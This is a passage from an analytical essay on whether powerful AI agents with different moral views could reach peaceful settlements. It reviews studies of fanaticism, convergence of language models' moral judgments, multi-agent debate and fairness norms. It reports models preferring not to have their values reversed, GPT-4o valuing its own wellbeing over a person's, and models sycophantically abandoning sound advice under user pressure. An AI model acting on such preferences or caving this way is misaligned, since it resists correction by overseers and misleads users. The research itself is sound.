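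The figures probably overstate how many people would create a hell. The analysis leaves out almost two thirds of those surveyed, the online samples don't represent their countries, and some participants may have clicked through abstract questions without much thought. Agreement with the statement was only modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so many of those who agreed may have been neither sadists nor fanatics. Most people who agreed will also never have the power to act on such a view. The survey is better evidence that some ordinary people in very different cultures have this wish than of how common it is.

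### Would fanatical views survive idealization?

Althaus and colleagues doubt that fanatics would give up their views if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating people's wishes to what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were, but a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to doubt. Many fanatics also reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs, for example because they believe God has revealed the truth and revising it is heresy.

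The essay imagines the leader of a theocracy who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. Accepting the truth would mean admitting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his deepest wishes might spare him that admission and change the world to fit his beliefs.

The argument is convincing if the leader decides how to idealize his own views. It is less convincing for idealized moral reasoning as defined here, which includes full information whether or not the reasoner welcomes it. If no God commands the executions, the idealized leader knows this, and every aim that depended on the command loses its basis. He might still want heretics to suffer, since no fact contradicts that wish. Idealization therefore seems likely to remove fanatical aims that rest on factual errors, but it could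 leave those that an agent holds for their own sake.

A superhuman moral reasoner should not be absolutely certain of its moral views either. Under the rules of probability, an agent that assigns a claim a probability of exactly 1 can never revise it, whatever it learns, so it can't correct the claim if it is wrong. A superhuman moral reasoner is thus unlikely to have all three fanatical characteristics. But an agent that is 99% sure of a terrible view may act much like one that is completely sure.

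### Which obstacles need a human mind?

Some of the obstacles to compromise found in these studies depend more on human psychology than others. The table's assessment of each is a judgment, since none of the studies tested artificial agents.

| Obstacle | Example among humans | Could a calm artificial reasoner share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at an offer | Absolutists support violence more when offered money | It need not, though it might refuse bribes as a policy |
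| Loyalty to a group | People who fuse their identity with a cause will die for it | Only if its design or training produced something similar |
| Overconfidence | The Islamic State fights a far stronger coalition | Less likely if it also reasons well about facts |
| Pressure from supporters | Voters punish politicians who compromise | Yes, if it answers to people with strong convictions |
| Judging procedures by results | A vigilante killing seems as fair as an execution after a trial | Yes, if it values only outcomes |
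| Refusal to price a good | Settlers reject any payment for land | Yes |
| Absolute prohibition | Imperial Japan treats surrender as unthinkable | Yes |
| A wish to punish | Some people want evildoers to suffer forever | Yes |

Philosophers have defended retribution without appealing to anger. Immanuel Kant held that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though nobody would be left to deter or protect. An agent that accepted his argument could want to punish W without feeling anything toward it.

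An agent also doesn't need emotion to refuse to put a price on certain goods. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites brain-imaging studies in which people showed less activity in regions involved in weighing costs and benefits when they expressed willingness to fight and die for sacred values than when they did so for other values. The participants were chosen for their extreme views, but the result is consistent with people applying a rule instead of calculating, and a machine can also apply a rule.

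Such a refusal need not prevent peace. Suppose W will never trade wilderness for anything else, however valuable. If it expects a war to save 36 units of wilderness on average, it will still prefer a settlement that leaves 45 units wild, and it can choose between them without deciding what a forest is worth in money. If H offers only 30 units, no payment will make up the difference, but a promise to protect 10 more units somewhere else will. This fits earlier laboratory findings, cited by Ginges and colleagues, that people may accept trading one sacred value for another even though they are outraged at trading a sacred value for money. A prohibition is stricter, since an agent that must never consent to the loss of any wilderness would have to refuse all these deals.

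The absolutists in the experiments opposed a deal more when they were offered money, and this backfire effect distinguishes their angry refusal from a calm one. An agent that merely refuses to sell should ignore the money and oppose the deal as much as before. Negotiators who can't be angered could make clumsy offers to each other and try again, which people in a violent conflict often can't do.

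But the same difference would remove one remedy, symbolic concessions, which made absolutists less hostile without giving them any land, money or greater confidence in the deal. Apologies and recognition probably work on people because people care about respect and whether the other side has also suffered a loss. Unless W cares about these things too, an apology from H will be worth nothing to it, and H will have to offer more forest.

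## Experiments with AI systems: agreement and bargaining among models

Researchers can copy an AI system, change one condition and compare what the copies do, which they can't do with a person. Most of the experiments use *language models*, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (*pre-training*), then use examples and feedback to change how it behaves (*post-training*). These models disagree less about ethics than people do, but good moral reasoning is only one possible cause.

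### How well current models reason about ethics

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, tests models against criteria that philosophers wrote for analyzing moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether the analysis identifies everyone affected, and another language model checks which ones the answer meets. The researchers concluded that the moral reasoning of leading models was lacking and partial. A model's size and its scores on popular reasoning tests did not explain how well it did.

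Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that this test underestimates the models, because a good answer to a dilemma need not mention everything its author noticed. They asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered in 100 cases, weighted by the importance of each criterion.

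| Model | In an ordinary analysis | In its own list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (a small model) | 53.5% | 86.2% |

On average, a model's list also contained about five considerations that the philosopher's list lacked, and omitted about two that the philosopher had included. For this comparison, Zhu and Lazar chose cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most ideas of their own. They conclude that models match or exceed experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing considerations.

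The small model covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the list-writing task hardly distinguishes weak models from strong ones. The task's results also call for caution because a longer list is more likely to include somebody else's points, and language models helped decide which points matched. The small model did much worse at writing an analysis, which required selecting and organizing considerations.

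These results mostly concern finding moral considerations, and the evidence on weighing them is less impressive. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite a study in which a model rivaled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, but people may rate advice highly even when it is wrong. None of these evaluations justifies calling a current model a superhuman moral reasoner.

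### Easy cases and disputed ones

When models answer moral questions separately, they usually give the same verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of judgments. Leading models matched each other more often, about 91% of the time on average. But models and people differed in the moral grounds they gave, so their agreement may not extend to new cases.

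*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports yes-or-no verdicts from five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios, including trolley problems and dilemmas about autonomous weapons. Overall agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, but alpha was only 0.08 on the other 21.

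The second figure sounds worse than it is, because Madur selected those 21 scenarios for their disagreement. Five models form ten pairs. Six pairs agree if one model dissents, and four agree if the models split three to two. The average was 5.4 agreeing pairs, which would result if one model dissented in about 15 scenarios and the models split three to two in about six.

Madur then switched on each model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. This is weak evidence that reasoning leads to convergence, because the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Scenarios chosen for high disagreement also tend to show less of it when retested, even if nothing has changed. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, which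 suggests that new disagreements on the other scenarios offset most of the improvement.

Reasoning changed the models' verdicts on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the ethical theory cited in their answers on 9% to 19%. The amount of reasoning was small and uneven. Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

### Do more capable models have more similar preferences?

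The best-known evidence of convergence among models comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the numbers predicted the model's choices as well as possible. If two models assign utilities *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* to the same outcomes, the similarity between their preferences is

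Σ*uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ*uᵢ*² × √Σ*vᵢ*²).

This measure is 1 when one model's utilities are a fixed positive multiple of the other's. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, and the trend held across model families.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. Some of the preferences they found also make moral insight an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers inferred these rates from curves fitted to many choices, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. If asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

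Models with similar preferences about familiar outcomes may also have differences that would matter later, so researchers cannot infer how models would use a galaxy from their views on health care. The two utilitarians, A and B, would agree on a questionnaire about ordinary happy lives. If it covered all three of their options for using resources, their similarity by the formula above would be only about 0.10.

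Two other trends in these data are relevant to peace. More capable models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that gave them coercive power, which is encouraging. They also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which their own preferences would be reversed, and an agent with that attitude might be reluctant to accept a value merger. These are choices on a questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues say they do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

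Newer models still have much in common. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine developers made 29,134 choices involving acts that represented care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers scored the acts with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Sanctity had the lowest average in all ten models, while authority had the highest in eight and loyalty in two. But the differences were small. Authority averaged 1,019 and sanctity 972, and on the usual Elo scale that gap means a model would choose the higher-rated act about 57% of the time.

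### When models discuss a moral question

Models that begin with different verdicts often reach agreement through discussion, but which model changes its verdict can depend on the discussion's format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models judge 1,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing disputes that especially divided commenters. Two models answered at the same time, each picking one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change it merely to reach consensus.

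The pairs agreed immediately in half to two thirds of the disputes. The table shows the percentage of all 1,000 disputes in which they never agreed, and the percentage in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | No agreement after four rounds | Changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
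| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini began with different verdicts in 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT in only six. Judging from these counts alone, GPT may have had better arguments or may have been unusually stubborn.

But GPT readily agreed when the models answered in turn. When Claude answered first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40% in the opposite order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 9.2 times as high for each model that had already given it in that round. If GPT would otherwise choose a verdict 30% of the time, one earlier answer with that verdict would raise this to about 80%. For Claude, the odds were only 1.03 times as high, which would raise 30% to about 31%.

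Who was to blame in a dispute doesn't depend on which model speaks first. Claude's explanation may have influenced GPT more when GPT spoke second because GPT had not yet given a verdict. But speaking second hardly affected Claude, so GPT's agreement was probably due partly to deference. The reasons the models gave also converged. In debates that started with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The models may have come to share values or may only have borrowed each other's vocabulary.

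Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and they describe the three models as outdated because newer models reason before they answer. They also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely changed its verdict in either format.

Discussion can change the judgments of even identical copies of a model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models. They had two or three copies of each model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds and asked them to work toward a shared judgment. Each copy rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 to 7. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, copies in groups gave higher ratings than copies that answered alone. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as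 high. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, which one study of people attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models did not all follow that pattern. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best results. Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some choices with the worst results. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that greater impartiality explains part of the shift. But their estimates for individual models seem to show three becoming significantly less impartial in groups and none significantly more.

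A developer who tests one copy of H therefore can't be sure what a thousand copies would decide together. If powerful agents shifted as these models did, copies of H might talk each other into a war that each would have rejected alone, and their agreement would not mean that they had found a better answer.

### Discussions with little to disagree about

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. The agents' models came from five developers and included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents rated the same considerations and ranked the same policies as the human participants. Flechtner did 1,980 runs and left out the discussion in a third of them to see how much answers changed without it.

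The AI agents discussed the issues about as respectfully as people and justified their positions about as well, but their answers started out only about a third as far apart. The average distance between two people's answers was 18.8 before discussion and 17.6 afterward. For AI agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it went from 6.5 to 6.8. Groups that combined models from different developers started out about 9.5 apart, about half the human figure.

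Flechtner also measured whether members who saw the considerations alike preferred similar policies. This is close to the meta-agreement that List and colleagues studied, because people can have it while wanting different things. For each pair of members, let *C* be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *P* the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The group's score, the Deliberative Reason Index, is

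1 − 2 × the average of |*C* − *P*|.

If H and W had correlations of −0.8 on both considerations and policies, they would score 1, the maximum, because their opposed views on the considerations would match their opposed policy preferences. If they had a correlation of 0.8 on considerations but only 0.2 on policies, they would score −0.2.

Human assemblies raised their scores by an average of 0.099, while AI groups with detailed instructions gained about 0.029. The AI groups gained most, about 0.24, on a local question about a bridge. Their scores fell on more contested questions, such as Swiss health care reform and how the city of Uppsala should treat begging. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared view. These discussions are therefore weak evidence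 of how models would handle a serious moral disagreement.

### Why models agree

This agreement has four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true. The models may reason well enough to find the same answers. They may have learned the same views from the same texts, or developers may have given them similar values in post-training. When models talk to each other, they may defer to one another.

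*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) studied models' deference to users. In each conversation, a user made a claim about a contested question and then insisted on it without new evidence. In the paper's illustration, a user wants to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against the plan, the user objects that this is too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan.

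Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on a new argument, new evidence or a value not yet considered. They counted unclear cases as giving in, which probably overstated the models' compliance. The models held firm most often on factual questions and gave in most often on personal and professional ones, which no fact could settle. Moral disputes between agents may be more like these personal and professional questions.

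Post-training rewards models for pleasing people, so their deference to users doesn't prove that they will defer to each other. GPT-4.1's behavior when it spoke second suggests that some models do. But deference can't explain why models give the same verdicts when they answer separately, as they did in the studies of moral labels and preferences.

Better reasoning could explain why more capable models have more similar preferences. But if it were the main cause, reasoning mode should bring models closer together on disputed questions, and Madur found only weak signs of this. We would also expect capable models to lose arbitrary preferences, such as valuing lives differently by country. A defender of this explanation could fairly reply that current models reason too little and too poorly for the effect to appear, but then their agreement is not yet evidence that ideal reasoners would converge.

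Shared training is the simplest explanation of agreement between models that answer separately, but it is much harder to tell which stage of training is responsible. Most leading models learn from overlapping texts, and their developers want them to be helpful and inoffensive. Post-training can change a model's values. For example, Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. If several companies trained toward the same target, they could make their models agree, whether or not they intended to.

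A cleaner experiment would train several equally capable models on texts from societies that had little contact with one another, and avoid teaching them moral views in post-training. If the models disagreed at first but came to agree as they reasoned more, without seeing each other's answers, better reasoning would be a much stronger explanation for their agreement. Until then, models that agree may all be making the same moral error.

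### Agents with different ideas of fairness

H and W might both want a fair settlement but fail to reach one because they disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to obtain numerical rewards. These agents were much simpler than language models. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between B and S and receive the following payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

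| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. A rule that maximizes the lower payoff selects S, because the second player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the payoffs, selects tossing a coin that both players can see to decide between B and S. The average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for always choosing B or always choosing S. All three rules are impartial, because each would select the same option if the players traded places.

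As with the two officials who each had to choose a rule, neither player can gain by switching alone. Cooperation can fail only because the players don't settle on the same choice.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat. These agents worked out how both players should behave to maximize a particular *welfare function*, a rule (such as the utilitarian one) for ranking outcomes. They then cooperated on those terms and punished partners who seemed to cheat. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In games with several ways, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse, and pairs with different ones did much worse.

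In the game above, one agent would keep choosing B while the other kept choosing S, and both would get nothing. The researchers also used a more complicated game in which players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins require cooperation and benefit one player more than the other. A player following a more egalitarian rule sometimes took a coin alone to reduce the inequality. A utilitarian partner could mistake this for cheating and punish it, even though both agents were trying to be fair.

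To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues designed *norm-adaptive policies*, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. An agent with such a policy starts with one welfare function from a set it is willing to use. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes the partner only for behavior that a different welfare function wouldn't explain. Cooperation improved considerably when at least one agent was norm-adaptive. In the game above, pairs failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common. If both agents accept the same two functions and choose between them at random whenever they clash, they match half the time, so the chance that they still disagree after five tries is 1 in 32.

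But a partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent willing to follow either rule will end up following the only rule its partner accepts. Suppose two flexible agents settle on B and S equally often, and ignore the few rounds they lose before settling. Choosing whether to be flexible is then itself a game between the two players.

| | Second player is flexible | Second player insists on S |
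|---|---|---|
| First player is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First player insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Norm-adaptive policies help agents that are willing to compromise on fairness, but each agent still has an incentive to be the one that refuses, as in the game of Chicken.

Agents can limit the damage by refusing to adopt unreasonable norms. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players could cooperate for payoffs of 15 and 10 or of 1 and 11. The second outcome has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less, so no impartial welfare function would choose it. A flexible agent could refuse that outcome while remaining open to any impartial rule. In the simpler game, however, B and S each have an impartial rule in their favor, so this test would not decide between them.

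The experiments made the problem easier than it would be for H and W, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers gave them a short list of welfare functions to choose from. H would have to infer W's idea of fairness from its behavior, and W could misrepresent that idea to get a better deal. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about which principles to use, but such agents could disagree about how to deliberate.

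### Language models with assigned values

Researchers can give language model agents different moral views by describing those views in the agents' instructions. Flechtner tried this in a small follow-up experiment with 60 discussions on three topics. Each group had five agents, and each agent's instructions described a different set of concerns, taken from clusters of real citizens' survey answers. The instructions did not specify which policies to prefer.

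The instructions moved the agents' initial answers much further apart, raising the average distance from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with 18.8 for humans. During the discussion, the agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies. Human participants moved closer on both, and more on the policies. The AI groups' score for consistent reasoning did not improve.

Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences. They may instead have made polite concessions to each other's concerns while keeping to their assigned roles. Either way, this kind of agreement would do little to bring peace, because H could say that wilderness matters a great deal and still want to fill all 100 units with happy minds.

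Sachdeva and van Nuenen also changed their models' instructions. When told to emphasize empathy and understanding, the models mentioned that value 20% to 40% more often, but their debates otherwise changed little. Instructions about how to argue had larger effects. Models told to prioritize convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less often and reached consensus much less often. Models told to care about consensus as much as correctness changed their verdicts more often but did not reach consensus more often, apparently because their new verdicts still differed. For H and W, an instruction to win the argument could therefore matter more than some differences in the values they express.

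The language models in these experiments only exchanged opinions. They had no resources to divide and lost nothing if they failed to agree, so their behavior is weak evidence about how they would bargain. The reinforcement learners had something to lose but could not argue about ethics. An experiment closer to the case of H and W would give language models opposed moral aims and a shared stock of resources, and let them negotiate, make binding agreements or destroy part of the stock. Researchers could then repeat the negotiation with the same resources but different moral aims to see whether the aims affected the outcome.

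None of these experiments observed deployed agents, so none shows deployed AI systems coming into conflict over ethics. Such a case would be hard to identify from the outside, because two companies' agents might also obstruct each other if their owners have competing interests, if the agents have different information, or if one has misunderstood its task. To attribute a conflict to moral disagreement, investigators would need evidence that the agents would have cooperated if they had held the same moral view. They could test this by rerunning copies of both agents in the same situation and changing only the moral view of one.
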